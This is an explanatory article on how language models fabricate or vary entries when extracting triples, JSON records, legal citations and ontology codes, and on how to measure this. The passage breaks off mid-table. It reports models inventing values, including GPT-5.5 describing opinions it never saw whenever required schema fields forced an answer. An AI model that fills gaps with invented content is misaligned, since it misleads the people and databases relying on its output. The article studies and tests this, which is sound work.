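# Fabricated and unstable output when language models extract structured knowledge, and how to test for it

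## Structured knowledge tasks and the kinds of error in their output

Many organisations now use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to write the records their software needs, including table rows, catalogue entries and database links. The user supplies a contract, a scientific article or only a topic, and describes the form the answer must take. The model returns structured output, which is output in a fixed form that a program can read, such as a list of facts or a file in JSON or XML (two common notations for labelled data). This output is hard to rely on because some entries are fabricated, with no basis in the document or in the world, and some change when the user sends exactly the same request again.

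### Triples, schemas and ontologies

A triple is a fact in three parts: a subject, a relation and an object. The *RDF 1.2 Primer* (2026), from the web standards body W3C, gives examples such as "Bob, is a friend of, Alice" and "Bob, is interested in, the Mona Lisa". The Mona Lisa can also be the subject of other triples, so triples link together into a graph. A knowledge base is a stored collection of such facts. *Knowledge Graphs* (Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2020) defines a knowledge graph as a graph whose nodes stand for things in the world and whose edges stand for relations between them.

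Take an invented passage from a company's annual report:

> In March 2025 Velmark Foods bought Brindle Dairy, a cheese maker with its head office in Leeds. Brindle supplies Halden Stores, Quill Hotels and Corvane Cafés. Velmark's chief executive, Ana Ruiz, came from Castor Group.

A careful reader who may use only the relations "acquired", "has head office in", "supplies" and "is chief executive of" would write six triples:

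1. Velmark Foods, acquired, Brindle Dairy
2. Brindle Dairy, has head office in, Leeds
3. Brindle Dairy, supplies, Halden Stores
4. Brindle Dairy, supplies, Quill Hotels
5. Brindle Dairy, supplies, Corvane Cafés
6. Ana Ruiz, is chief executive of, Velmark Foods

The restriction to four relations is part of a schema, the rules for which fields, types, relations and values an output may contain. The schema might also require a company on both sides of "acquired" and a person on the left of "is chief executive of". *TRIAGE* (TahmasebiMoradi, Schott and Royer, 2026) reduces compliance to three yes-or-no checks on each triple: whether the relation is on the permitted list, whether the subject has a permitted type, and whether the object has one. A triple can pass all three and still be false. For example, "Ana Ruiz, is chief executive of, Castor Group" has a person on the left and a company on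 the right, as the schema requires.

An ontology is a formal vocabulary of the classes and relations in a domain, often with an identifier for each term. It defines what the terms mean, and Hogan and colleagues stress that these definitions are conventions. For example, if an ontology defines an event as having exactly one venue, the Olympics do not count as an event in that ontology because they have several venues.

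Identifiers matter because names are ambiguous. Munich, for example, is both a city and a film. In *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) built a knowledge base of 38.4 million triples from the answers of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and compared it with a version that distinguished entities by name alone. The eurozone has 21 member countries, but the name-only version listed 365 members and the version with identifiers listed 30.

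### Extraction and elicitation

A model can produce structured output by extraction, from a document supplied with the request, or by elicitation, from what it retains from training. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2025) describes a common procedure for elicitation. A program prompts the model for triples about one starting entity, picks out the named entities among the triples' objects, asks for triples about each of those, and repeats this until no new entities appear. Runs with GPT-4.1-mini that started from the DAX 40, an index of large German companies, ended with about 270 named entities and 1,660 triples on average.

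The two tasks differ in their ground truth, the standard for judging whether an entry is right or wrong. In extraction, the standard is the document. *Extracting ontology-compliant knowledge from scientific text describing irradiated materials* (2026) counts as a hallucination any triple that lacks corresponding evidence in the input text. Suppose a model reads the passage above and returns "Velmark Foods, has head office in, Rotterdam". The entry may well be true, but in extraction it is fabricated because nothing in the passage supports it. In elicitation, the same triple would be right if the head office is in Rotterdam and fabricated if it is not.

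Elicited triples are judged by whether they are true of the world, which in practice means checking them against whatever evidence a judge can find on the web. Successive versions of GPTKB, a series of knowledge bases elicited from OpenAI's models, show how much the results depend on that evidence. For the first version, *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024) reports that a language model judged each triple against five search snippets. It classed 31% of triples as following from the snippets, 61% as plausible and 7% as false. *GPTKB v1.5* (2025) reports that 75.5% of triples from GPT-4.1 were true and 19.5% were false, while a manual check of 100 triples found 14% false. Some triples could not be decided, mostly because parts of them made no sense.

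Hu and colleagues had a person judge 200 triples from the newest version. The judge rated 94.5% true and 2.0% false. Both the models and the judging conditions improved over these years. *GPTKB 2.0* (2026), a shorter paper on the same knowledge base, reports that the true share fell to 80% when the judge saw each triple without a description of its subject. Part of the apparent rise in accuracy therefore comes from entries being easier for a judge to understand.

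Absence from a reference source is weak evidence of fabrication. Hu and colleagues found that 36.8% of a sample of their entities had no entry in Wikidata, a volunteer-run knowledge base, yet web sources confirmed 90.5% of such entities as real. Under what Hogan and colleagues call the open-world assumption, a fact missing from a graph may still be true. Extraction from a document can use the opposite, closed-world assumption, which treats a missing fact as false, because a checker can read the whole document.

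### Errors in one output, and how to score them

Suppose a model returns five entries for the Velmark passage.

| Entry in the output | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Velmark Foods, acquired, Brindle Dairy | right |
| Brindle Dairy, has head office in, Leeds | right |
| Brindle Dairy, supplies, Halden Stores | right |
| Ana Ruiz, is chief executive of, Castor Group | grounded but wrong |
| Velmark Foods, has head office in, Rotterdam | fabricated |

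A grounded but wrong entry contains text from the document, but in the wrong place. Castor Group occurs in the passage, so a search for the name would find it. The output also has three omissions, or true entries left out: two of Brindle's customers and Ana Ruiz's real post.

*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) makes similar distinctions in a test of extraction from PDF files. It separates structural errors (invalid JSON or wrong nesting) from omissions, hallucinations and incorrectly extracted values. It also distinguishes missing fields from fields explicitly marked as empty. Valid JSON did not reliably indicate correct content. When the six tested models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, returned valid JSON, 72.9% of the fields passed.

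The most common kind of error depends on the task. For elicitation, *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) finds that most hallucinations attach an incorrect object to a real subject, so the entry looks familiar at a glance. For extraction, *Are Large Language Models Effective Knowledge Graph Constructors?* (2025) finds that recent models such as GPT-5.4 rarely produce hallucinated or irrelevant content. Coverage varies more. GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite produced fewer triples per passage, which may partly explain their lower comprehensiveness scores. A team that checks extraction output only for fabricated content will therefore miss many of its errors.

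Three standard scores compare an output with a reference list, here the six triples of the careful reader:

- precision = right entries in the output ÷ all entries in the output
- recall = right entries in the output ÷ all entries in the reference list
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Three of the five entries in the output are correct, so its precision is 3/5 = 0.60. The reference has six entries, so recall is 3/6 = 0.50. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 2 × 0.60 × 0.50 ÷ (0.60 + 0.50), or about 0.55. F1 stays close to the lower of the two scores, so a model cannot get a high F1 by returning a single entry that is likely to be correct or by returning as many entries as possible.

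The three scores don't distinguish between kinds of error. They would all stay the same if the misplaced chief executive were replaced with a second invention. Calculating them also requires alignment, which means deciding which entries in two lists count as the same. "Brindle Dairy Ltd" should probably match "Brindle Dairy", while two order numbers that differ in one digit should not. Ferguson and colleagues let the schema set the rule for each field: exact match for identifiers, a margin for amounts, and sameness of meaning for names. In open-ended elicitation, recall usually can't be calculated, because its denominator is the number of true facts and nobody has a complete list of them.

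### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. Temperature, written T, is a setting that controls how even the draw is:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ/T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

If the only two possible continuations at T = 1 are "Leeds", with probability 0.70, and "Rotterdam", with probability 0.30, then their probabilities become 0.84 and 0.16 at T = 0.5, and 0.60 and 0.40 at T = 2. By convention, T = 0 means the software always takes the most probable token. Each token depends on those before it, so a different draw near the start of a list can change all the entries that follow.

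Temperature 0 does not make the output repeatable, since some variation comes from how servers run the computation. Giordano and Razniewski ran their DAX 40 request ten times at temperature 0 and compared the runs in pairs. Only about half of the names found in either run appeared in both. Some of the difference was in wording, and a looser comparison by meaning matched 69% of the names.

Some models no longer let users adjust the temperature. The *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists temperature, top_p and top_k among the parameters that the model ignores. The last two limit sampling to the most likely tokens. OpenRouter also lists all three as ignored by the earlier Claude Opus 4.7. Users of these models can still measure the variation in output, but they cannot use these settings to reduce it.

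### Stable and unstable entries

A repeat is another run with the same input, prompt, model and settings. Suppose we run the Velmark request ten times. Each entry is either right or wrong, and either stable (it appears in most runs) or unstable (it appears in some runs but not others).

| | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| **Right** | Velmark acquired Brindle: 10 of 10 runs | Brindle supplies Quill Hotels: 4 of 10 runs |
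| **Wrong** | Ana Ruiz is chief executive of Castor Group: 9 of 10 runs | Velmark has its head office in Rotterdam: 3 of 10 runs |

The table leaves out one kind of omission, a correct entry that is missing from every run. If all ten outputs omitted the fact that Brindle supplies Corvane Cafés, comparing them could not reveal the gap. The table already covers intermittent omissions, because a correct entry that appears in four runs is omitted from the other six. An analyst should choose the threshold between stable and unstable, say eight runs in ten, before looking at the results.

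Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, distinguish two kinds of wrong answer in question answering. They call a wrong answer a confabulation if it is also arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. In other cases, a model is consistently wrong, for instance because it learned a common misconception.

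In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that a model repeats when it is sampled again. They called an error self-consistent when the model's most probable answer was wrong and 15 further samples all had the same meaning as that answer. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, inconsistent errors became much rarer as model size increased, while self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly. The models are now old and the questions had single short answers, so the proportions may not carry over to long lists of triples. The finding is still a reason to expect that a stronger model will repeat a larger share of its mistakes.

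A fabricated entry can be stable or unstable. The Rotterdam office appeared in three runs out of ten above, but it could as easily have appeared in all ten, for example if the schema had required a head office for every company. A correct entry can also be unstable, as Quill Hotels shows. Fabrication and instability therefore need separate tests. Comparing the output with the source tests for fabrication, and repeating the extraction tests for instability. TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues' framework also measures support in the source text separately from agreement between runs.

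In a comparison of methods, a real error is one that persists across runs and can therefore be attributed to the method. Run-to-run noise is error that might disappear in another run. A fabricated entry that appears in only some runs still does harm if it reaches a database. A pipeline may also invent different entries in each run but about the same number of them. In that case the particular entries are noise, but the rate of invention is a real error.

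### A pipeline for 200 company reports

A team with 200 annual reports might want to know which companies own or supply which others, and who runs each company. Its pipeline sends each report to a model with the four-relation schema above, then merges the resulting triples into one knowledge base. At about 25 entries per report, that makes 5,000 entries, too many to check all of them by hand. The team also has a second prompt with a slightly higher F1 on the reports the team has checked, and must decide whether to switch to it.

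Two kinds of random variation in the score affect that decision. Prediction noise occurs because the model answers the same item differently from run to run. Data noise occurs because the team scored one sample of reports and not another.

The team first checks single entries against the report, the schema and any register of company identifiers. It then inspects the schema for fields that lead the model to invent a value. Next, it repeats runs with nothing changed to measure how much the output varies. It needs that baseline to interpret variants, which are runs with one thing deliberately changed, such as the prompt wording or the model. It then uses the repeats and variants to assess how far agreement between runs is evidence that an entry is right. Last, it tests whether the second prompt's lead is larger than prediction noise and data noise alone would produce.

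## Checking each entry against its source, its schema and its identifiers

A program can run five checks on each of the 5,000 entries from the company reports, starting with the one that takes the least computation. An entry that fails one check can skip the rest. The examples below use the Velmark passage and a schema with an added field for each company's number in a public register.

| Check | Catches | Lets through |
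|---|---|---|
| Does the output parse? | A list that breaks off in the middle of an entry | Any false entry in well-formed output |
| Does the schema allow the relation? | "Ana Ruiz, came from, Castor Group", which is true but uses a fifth relation | "Velmark Foods, has head office in, Rotterdam" |
| Does the entry occur in the source? | The Rotterdam entry, because the passage never mentions Rotterdam | "Ana Ruiz, is chief executive of, Castor Group" |
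| Does the identifier exist? | A company number that the register never issued | The number of some other company |
| Does the identifier belong to that name? | The number of some other company | A correct number in a false triple |

The entry listing Ana Ruiz as chief executive of Castor Group is wrong, but it passes every check. The error can be found only by comparing the whole triple with the sentence it was extracted from.

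### Parsing and permitted relations

A parser, a program that reads JSON or XML, rejects output that breaks the notation's rules. Ferguson and colleagues gave 35 PDFs to each of six models, and 103 of the 210 attempts produced no valid JSON. In 31 cases the only fault was an extra comma before a closing bracket, which a repair program can delete without changing the content. Another 41 attempts returned nothing a parser could read. An upload limit of 100 pages blocked 20 more, nine outputs broke off early, and two requests were too long for the model.

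Model providers offer a structured output mode that blocks any token that would break the schema. In this test, the mode reduced the number of valid outputs from 107 to 77. Each provider supports only part of the JSON Schema standard, and all three rejected the résumé schema, which had yielded 26 valid outputs when pasted into the prompt. The mode suits small, shallow schemas better than large ones.

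Another way to handle malformed output is to ask the model again. In *From Judgments to Issues*, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek V3 to turn 328,605 Italian tax-court judgments into XML records of the legal issues, facts and citations in each. Fewer than 3% of outputs had invalid XML syntax and fewer than 5% violated the schema. The pipeline sent those judgments back to the model until the output passed. A retry generates the whole record again, so its facts and citations can change as well as its formatting.

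Valid output can also be incomplete. In July 2026, Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues published a second benchmark named *ExtractBench*, unrelated to the first, with 370 business documents. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9% on documents of up to ten pages and 27.9% on those of more than 50. On long documents, systems failed mostly by omitting whole records and seldom misread the ones they returned. A parser cannot detect the omission if the shortened list is closed properly, but comparing the number of records in the output with the number of rows in the source table will often reveal it.

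The schema check comes next. Wesslund, Stenström and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Triplet Extraction from Financial Reports*, had no reference list of correct triples, so they measured what a program could test without one. Two of their measures concern the relation:

- ontology conformance = triples whose relation is on the permitted list ÷ all triples
- relation hallucination rate = triples whose relation is not on the permitted list ÷ all triples

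Conformance and the relation hallucination rate always add up to 100%. For example, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had a conformance of 92.7% on Volvo's 2024 annual report and a relation hallucination rate of 7.3%. The word "hallucination" is misleading here. One example sentence says that investing activities drove net cash. A triple with the relation "driven by" counts as a relation hallucination if the schema doesn't list that relation, even though the text supports the triple. This is a schema violation, and extending the schema may fix it.

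Conformance also depends on how the list of relations was made. Wesslund and colleagues first built a list by hand from the Volvo report and applied it to a report from Elekta, a medical equipment company. Llama's conformance fell to 89.4% on the Elekta report, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at 100% on both. They then had Gemini build a new list for each report by reading it in pieces and adding relations as needed. With these lists, both models reached 100% on both reports. This result is weaker than it looks because a list built from a report will naturally fit that report. A team that wants one knowledge base from 200 reports would also have to decide which relations in the 200 lists mean the same thing.

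### Finding the entry in the source

Wesslund and colleagues split each report into chunks of five sentences and defined two further rates:

- subject hallucination rate = triples whose subject has no match in the source chunk ÷ all triples
- object hallucination rate = triples whose object has no match in the source chunk ÷ all triples

In one of their examples, a chunk gives net cash as SEK 27.1 billion. A triple with the object "SEK 27.2 bn" has an object hallucination because that amount is not in the chunk.

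They measured both rates in two ways. A string match searches the chunk for the exact characters of the name or value. The hybrid method starts with the same search but passes every failure to a language model, which judges whether the chunk mentions the entity in different words. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the Volvo report, using a hand-written list of relations.

| | String match only | String match, then judge model |
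|---|---|---|
| Subject hallucination rate | 65.2% | 1.6% |
| Object hallucination rate | 22.5% | 0.24% |

The triples are the same in both columns. The string match failed so often because a good extraction rarely copies the subject word for word. Suppose the program cuts the Velmark passage into single sentences. The second reads "Brindle supplies Halden Stores, Quill Hotels and Corvane Cafés", and the correct subject is "Brindle Dairy". That sentence lacks the word "Dairy", so a string match would flag three correct triples. The same happens when a report uses "it" or "the Group", or a passive sentence that never names the company. Objects fail the match less often because many are amounts and dates that the model can copy.

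Searching the source for the exact text of an extracted amount can flag a correct value as an error. Financial reports often print last year's figure in brackets, as in "EBIT margin was 3.4 (4.9)%". The correct value is 3.4%, but the string "3.4%" doesn't appear in the text. A program can avoid this false alarm by comparing the number and the unit separately, but it should still require every digit to match.

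The reliability of the corrected rates depends on the judge model. Wesslund and colleagues reviewed ten of its decisions by hand and found all ten correct. This is weak evidence, since a judge that was wrong 26% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of getting all ten right (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). The judge cleared the subject in 63.6% of all triples, which lowered the subject rate from 65.2% to 1.6%. If about one in twenty of those decisions was wrong, the true subject rate would be about 4.8%, three times the reported figure. A team that uses a judge should review at least a hundred of its decisions, mostly ones that cleared an entry.

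The rates also cover only the parts of a triple. The judge checks the chunk for the subject and object, but neither method tests whether the text connects them as the triple states. The study also did not measure recall, so a model that returned only a few safe triples would have scored very well.

Checking an entry against its source is easier when the entry points to its evidence. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent that builds a knowledge graph in which every relation includes the identifiers of its supporting evidence. This evidence consists of short extracts that a language model made from web pages. A pipeline should also keep the original text, because checking a relation against an extract won't reveal mistakes in the extract itself.

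The source location given for a value can also be wrong. Zhang and colleagues count a value as grounded only if both the value and its location are right. The best system reached 84.9% when it had to give the correct page, but only 46.4% when it had to draw a box around the words. The overlap between that box and the correct one had to be at least half of the total area they covered together. A reviewer can therefore usually go straight to the right page, but will often have to search it. The general-purpose models and coding agents in the test returned no locations by default.

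### A citation filter for Italian tax judgments

Legal citations are easier to check than company names because most have an official identifier. Court decisions in Europe can have an ECLI number, EU documents have a CELEX number, and Italian legislation has a URN-NIR code. Piccioli and colleagues used Linkoln, a software library that finds citations in Italian text and converts them to these identifiers, a step called normalisation. "DPR 633/72" and "Presidential Decree no. 633 of 1972" share few characters, but they normalise to the same identifier, so a program can tell they are the same law.

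The filter tries three tests on each citation in the model's output:

1. **Text.** It removes spaces, punctuation and capitals from the citation and from the judgment, then searches for one in the other.
2. **Identifier.** It normalises the citation and every citation in the judgment, then looks for the same identifier.
3. **Number and year.** It searches the judgment for the number of the law or decision, then for the year within 100 characters of it.

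A citation stays if it passes any one of the tests, so the check as a whole is only as strict as the loosest test. The third test covers citations that Linkoln cannot resolve, for instance because a judge abbreviated a court's name in an unusual way.

General legal principles, such as proportionality, have no identifier or number, so two experts in tax law listed 182 accepted principles and their common variants. An extracted principle is kept only if it is on the list and its text occurs in the judgment. The experts compiled the list from the whole collection except the 50 judgments they kept for testing, so the list was not fitted to the test.

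The model produced 264 citations for those 50 judgments. The experts looked for each one in the text and found that 31 were fabricated.

| | Filter removed it | Filter kept it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fabricated** | 29 | 2 | 31 |
| **Valid** | 7 | 226 | 233 |
| **Total** | 36 | 228 | 264 |

A table like this is called a confusion matrix. Before filtering, 31 of 264 citations (11.7%) were fabricated. Afterwards, 2 of 228 (0.9%) were. The filter removed 94% of the fabricated citations, but it also removed 7 of the 233 valid ones (3%), so about one in five of its removals was a mistake.

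The two fabrications that survived were both court decisions, and both passed the third test. For example, a judgment might cite decision 412/2019 of a regional tax court, and the model might attribute it to the Supreme Court. The text and identifier would not match, but the citation would still pass because the number and year appear close together in the judgment. The filter could also compare the name of the court, but it would then remove some valid citations with abbreviated names. The filter can also miss invented citations in groups. The prompt told the model to put consecutive decisions into one item, and the filter removes an item only if every citation in it fails, so an invented citation stays if a real one in the same item passes.

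A fabrication rate of 0.9% still matters in a large collection. The 50 judgments were a random sample, so the full collection should contain about 1.5 million citations after filtering, of which about 13,000 would be fabricated. This estimate is very uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for the remaining rate runs from 0% to 2.3%, and the upper end would mean about 34,000 fabricated citations. The counts also come from a single run of a pipeline that returned different output for identical input.

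The filter tests only whether a citation occurs in the judgment. The experts rated about a quarter of the citations that passed the filter as irrelevant to the legal issue they were attached to, although most of these did occur in the text.

### Identifiers that models get wrong

In the tax pipeline, the program looked up the identifiers. Other pipelines, commonly those for biomedical databases, have the model supply them, which is much riskier. The Human Phenotype Ontology, a vocabulary of signs and symptoms of disease, gives ataxia (a loss of coordination) the identifier HP:0001251. The Gene Ontology is a similar vocabulary for genes and proteins, and one of its branches names the parts of a cell.

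In *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers*, Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025) asked two models for the identifier of every term in the first vocabulary and in the cell branch of the second. They gave each model the term and the required format, and told it to return only the identifier. They counted an answer as correct if it exactly matched the official identifier.

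| | Human Phenotype Ontology | Gene Ontology, cell parts |
|---|---|---|
| Terms tested | 18,988 | 4,023 |
| GPT-4o, correct | 8.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, correct | 9.3% | 16.7% |
| Terms that no database record uses | 40.4% | 54.4% |
| Correct among those unused terms | 0.3% | 0.4% |

A term counts as used here if curators have applied it to at least one disease or protein. The models were almost always wrong about unused terms. The table implies that they were right for about 15% of the used terms in the first vocabulary and 36% to 39% in the second.

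How well the models do depends on how often the identifier itself appears in print. In PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles, phenotype terms appeared about 31,000 times on average and their identifiers 1.1 times. Cell terms appeared about 4,000 times on average and their identifiers 9.9 times. The models did better on the cell vocabulary, even though its terms were rarer. A model could describe ataxia correctly and still have had little chance to learn its identifier.

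*From Memorization to Generalization* (Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2025) compared arbitrary codes with gene symbols that resemble names, such as TP53 for "tumor protein p53". GPT-4o gave the right symbol for 95.3% of protein names. On samples that balanced common and rare terms, it gave the right code for 35.6% of Gene Ontology terms and 8.8% of phenotype terms. With extra training, a small Llama model learned many of the Gene Ontology codes it was trained on, but it barely improved on terms outside that training.

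Unlike these tests, an older study separates invented codes from real ones. *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?* (Bombieri, Fiorini and colleagues, 2024) put the same kind of question to GPT-4 for all 42,854 terms of the Gene Ontology. About 13% of the answers were right, about 7% were codes that did not exist, and the other 80% or so were real codes that belonged to other terms. A program that only checked whether each code existed would have caught fewer than one in twelve wrong answers. This share varies by vocabulary. For ICD-10, the international classification of diseases, 30% of GPT-4's wrong answers were invented codes.

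A format check is weaker still, because most of the wrong codes had the right length and the right kind of characters. Repeated codes are a better warning sign. GPT-4 used only 12,308 different codes for the 42,854 terms, so many terms shared a code. When two terms with different meanings share a code, at least one entry is wrong, and a program can find such pairs without a copy of the ontology.

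All the models in these three studies date from 2024 or earlier, so their error rates should not be applied to current models. A team can measure its own model in an afternoon by drawing a few hundred terms from the vocabulary it uses, including rare ones, and requesting their identifiers with web search switched off. It can then count how many identifiers are right, how many do not exist and how many belong to another term. Testing only common terms would make the model look much more accurate than it is.

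It is safer to have the model return only the term in words and have a program look up its code in the official file. A person should check any term that is missing from the file. The same applies to the company numbers in the 200 annual reports. The model should extract "Brindle Dairy" and "Leeds", and a program should search the register for a company with that name in that city.

### Why published rates of fabrication differ

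The rates so far range from 0.24% for objects in the Volvo report to 69% for legal principles in the tax judgments. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the researchers counted.

The fabrication rate for legal principles depends on how fabrication is defined. The model listed 29 principles, and the experts counted 20 as fabricated, which gives the 69%. The rate for all other citations was 4.7% (11 of 235). But 12 of the 20 principles did occur in the judgment, as phrases such as "taxability of building areas" that the model had wrongly classed as principles. By the definitions used here, those 12 are grounded but wrong, and only 8 are fabricated. That lowers the rate for principles to 28% and the overall rate before filtering from 11.7% to 7.2%.

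Fabrication also becomes more likely as the output depends less on the source text. A model can copy an amount from an annual report. To list the principles in a court judgment, it has to decide what counts as a principle, and some judgments may contain none. An ontology code is usually not in the document at all, so the model has to recall it.

A published rate therefore predicts another pipeline's rate poorly unless both use the same unit (a whole triple, one part of it or a citation), the same test (a string match, a judge model or an expert) and the same stage (the model's raw output or what remains after a filter). The team with the 200 reports could truthfully report very different rates for the same 5,000 entries, as Wesslund and colleagues did when they obtained both 65.2% and 1.6%.

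### Null, missing and invented values

When a record has fixed fields, the document may have no value for one of them, a complication that doesn't arise with a list of triples. The correct output is then null, the JSON marker for an empty value, but a model may instead omit the field or invent a value. The two benchmarks named *ExtractBench* score these cases differently.

Ferguson and colleagues distinguish missing fields from nulls. They count a missing value as an omission and a value where null is correct as a hallucination. Zhang and colleagues treat a missing field as null, and they count null as correct when the document has no value. Under their scoring, omitting a value and inventing one each count as one wrong field.

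Suppose a schema has ten fields, and an annual report has values for six of them. Pipeline A returns four correct values, leaves out the other two, and returns null for the four empty fields. Pipeline B returns all six correct values, invents values for two of the empty fields, and returns null for the other two. Pipeline C returns a valid record with no fields in it.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
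| Correct fields by the rule of Zhang and colleagues | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| F1 if only actual values count | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0 |
| Omissions as Ferguson and colleagues define them | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Hallucinations as Ferguson and colleagues define them | 0 | 2 | 0 |

A and B tie under the first rule, and B scores higher under the second. The last two rows show that A loses true values, while B adds false ones. For a database of company ownership, where a false link could mislead a credit check, A may be the better choice despite its lower F1.

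Pipeline C scores 40% under the first rule for returning an empty record, and it would score 90% on a form where nine of ten fields are blank. Any score that gives credit for nulls should therefore appear next to the score of an empty record.

Ferguson and colleagues count every field of an invalid output as wrong. By that rule, the six models together got 4.6% of fields right, compared with 72.9% for valid outputs alone. The figure is low largely because no model produced valid JSON for financial filings, which have a schema of 369 fields and account for 84% of all fields. Without these filings, and with other failures still counted as wrong, the models got 28.0% right.

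The best score was 6.9% in the first benchmark and 95.6% in the second. The gap is little evidence of progress between February and July 2026, because the documents, schemas and scoring differ. The second benchmark averages over documents, so a form with hundreds of fields counts no more than a short invoice. It also requires exact matches for nearly everything once a program has standardised dates and spaces, whereas the first matches amounts and names loosely. The company behind the second benchmark also sells LlamaExtract, which came first in it.

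Neither headline score shows how often a system supplies a value for a field that was left blank. Zhang and colleagues call this the typical failure on dense forms, where a page has many labelled boxes and some are empty.

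## Fabrication caused by required fields and minimum counts

A model may invent a value for a blank field because the schema doesn't allow a truthful answer. Suppose the team with the 200 annual reports requires three fields in each company's record: its head office, its ownership ("listed", "private" or "state-owned") and a list of at least one customer. The passage about the Brindle purchase gives none of these for Velmark Foods.

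The ownership field is an enum, so its value must come from a fixed list, and every value on that list would be an unsupported claim. The other two fields hold free text, so the model could write "not stated" in them. But the schema contains no instruction to do so, and a database would store "not stated" as the name of a city and the name of a customer.

Such schemas are easy to write by accident. OpenAI's guide *Structured Outputs* tells developers to mark every field as required. A required field can still be left blank if its type also allows null, but a developer who marks every field as required without allowing null removes that option. The guide warns that the model always tries to follow the schema and may hallucinate when the input is unrelated to it. Replies can include a separate refusal message, but the guide describes this only for safety refusals, so a document that lacks the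 answer would not trigger it.

### How enforced decoding removes the option to refuse

If a schema is only pasted into the prompt, the model can still reply in prose that the document lacks the information. Enforced decoding, the method behind structured output modes, makes that reply impossible. The software tracks the output's position in the grammar, determines which tokens the grammar allows next, and gives all other tokens a probability of zero (*Decode-Time Grammars*, 2026). On this basis, Anthropic promises in *Structured outputs* that every required field will be present.

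The probabilities of the permitted tokens must still add up to 1, so the software scales them up:

new probability of token i = pᵢ ÷ (sum of pⱼ over all permitted tokens j)

Suppose each possible value for Velmark's ownership is one token, and the model gives these probabilities before the software applies the schema.

| Value | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| not stated | 0.900 | 0 |
| private | 0.080 | 0.80 |
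| listed | 0.015 | 0.15 |
| state-owned | 0.005 | 0.05 |

The model gave "private" a probability of 8%, but the schema makes it the answer in four runs out of five. The finished record doesn't show that the software removed 90% of the probability.

When the document does contain the answer, enforcing the schema makes much less difference. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) reports that schema constraints changed the accuracy of extracted values by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points in three models. *SO-Bench* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested extraction from images and found small losses. GPT-5 got 64.5% of fields right with the schema in the prompt and 62.7% in structured output mode, and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 76.2% and 71.8%. A team that tests a schema only on complete documents could therefore miss the problem.

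### One question in three formats

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, tested what models do when the document has no answer. The inputs were 40 invented social media posts on subjects such as health claims and city policy. Each came with counts of likes and replies but without the text of any reply, so any description of what people were saying had to be a fabrication. Thirteen models answered the same question about each post in three formats:

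- **Prose.** The model writes two to four sentences and can say that it has no evidence.
- **JSON with an escape value.** An escape value is a permitted value that means "no answer available". Here it was "insufficient_evidence" for enums and null for text and lists.
- **JSON with required fields.** The model must choose a sentiment from a fixed list, fill a list of themes up to a minimum length and supply a representative quote.

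The table shows the share of outputs that contained a fabrication. Each cell covers 40 trials, except the two JSON cells for Claude Opus 4.8, which cover 53.

| Model | Prose | JSON with escape value | JSON with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
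| Eight other open-weight models | 65–100% | 92–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5's results are the clearest evidence that an output format can cause fabrication. The model made one unsupported claim in 40 prose answers and none when the schema had an escape value. With required fields, it did so in all 40 trials, describing the opinions of people whose replies it had never seen.

The evidence that required fields cause fabrication is weaker for the open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Eight of the nine already fabricated in at least 82% of their prose answers, so required fields could not raise the rate much. The paper says that all nine ignored the escape value. This is nearly true of eight, but Gemma 4 26B avoided fabrication in 40% of trials when it had an escape value. The scoring also differed between formats, since a judge model scored the prose and a program scored the JSON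 by checking whether each field held a concrete value.

Haiku scored 0% because it refused the task. In all 40 trials with required fields, it wrote a prose explanation of why it could not fill them, and Opus broke the format in 39 of 53. These replies are truthful, but a parser reports them as malformed, and a pipeline may discard them or retry the request. GPT-5.5 with an escape value was the only combination that neither fabricated nor broke the format.

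An instruction in the prompt did not reliably replace an escape value. Usman told six models not to infer sentiment and to say so when they had no reactions to base it on. In an earlier version of the prose task, this instruction cut fabrication from 39% to 4%. With required fields, it made no difference to four of the six models, including GPT-5.5. The fabrication rate of Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, fell from 100% to 0% because it returned null everywhere. Each model had only ten trials, enough to show these extremes but not a moderate effect.

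### Enums and free text

A second set of inputs shows which fields cause the trouble. Usman wrote 20 customer support tickets with details such as priority and number of earlier contacts, but with a note that nobody had transcribed the call. GPT-5.5 again fabricated in none of the outputs in the first two formats and in all of those with required fields. The errors were concentrated in one field:

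| Required field | Type | Fabricated by GPT-5.5 |
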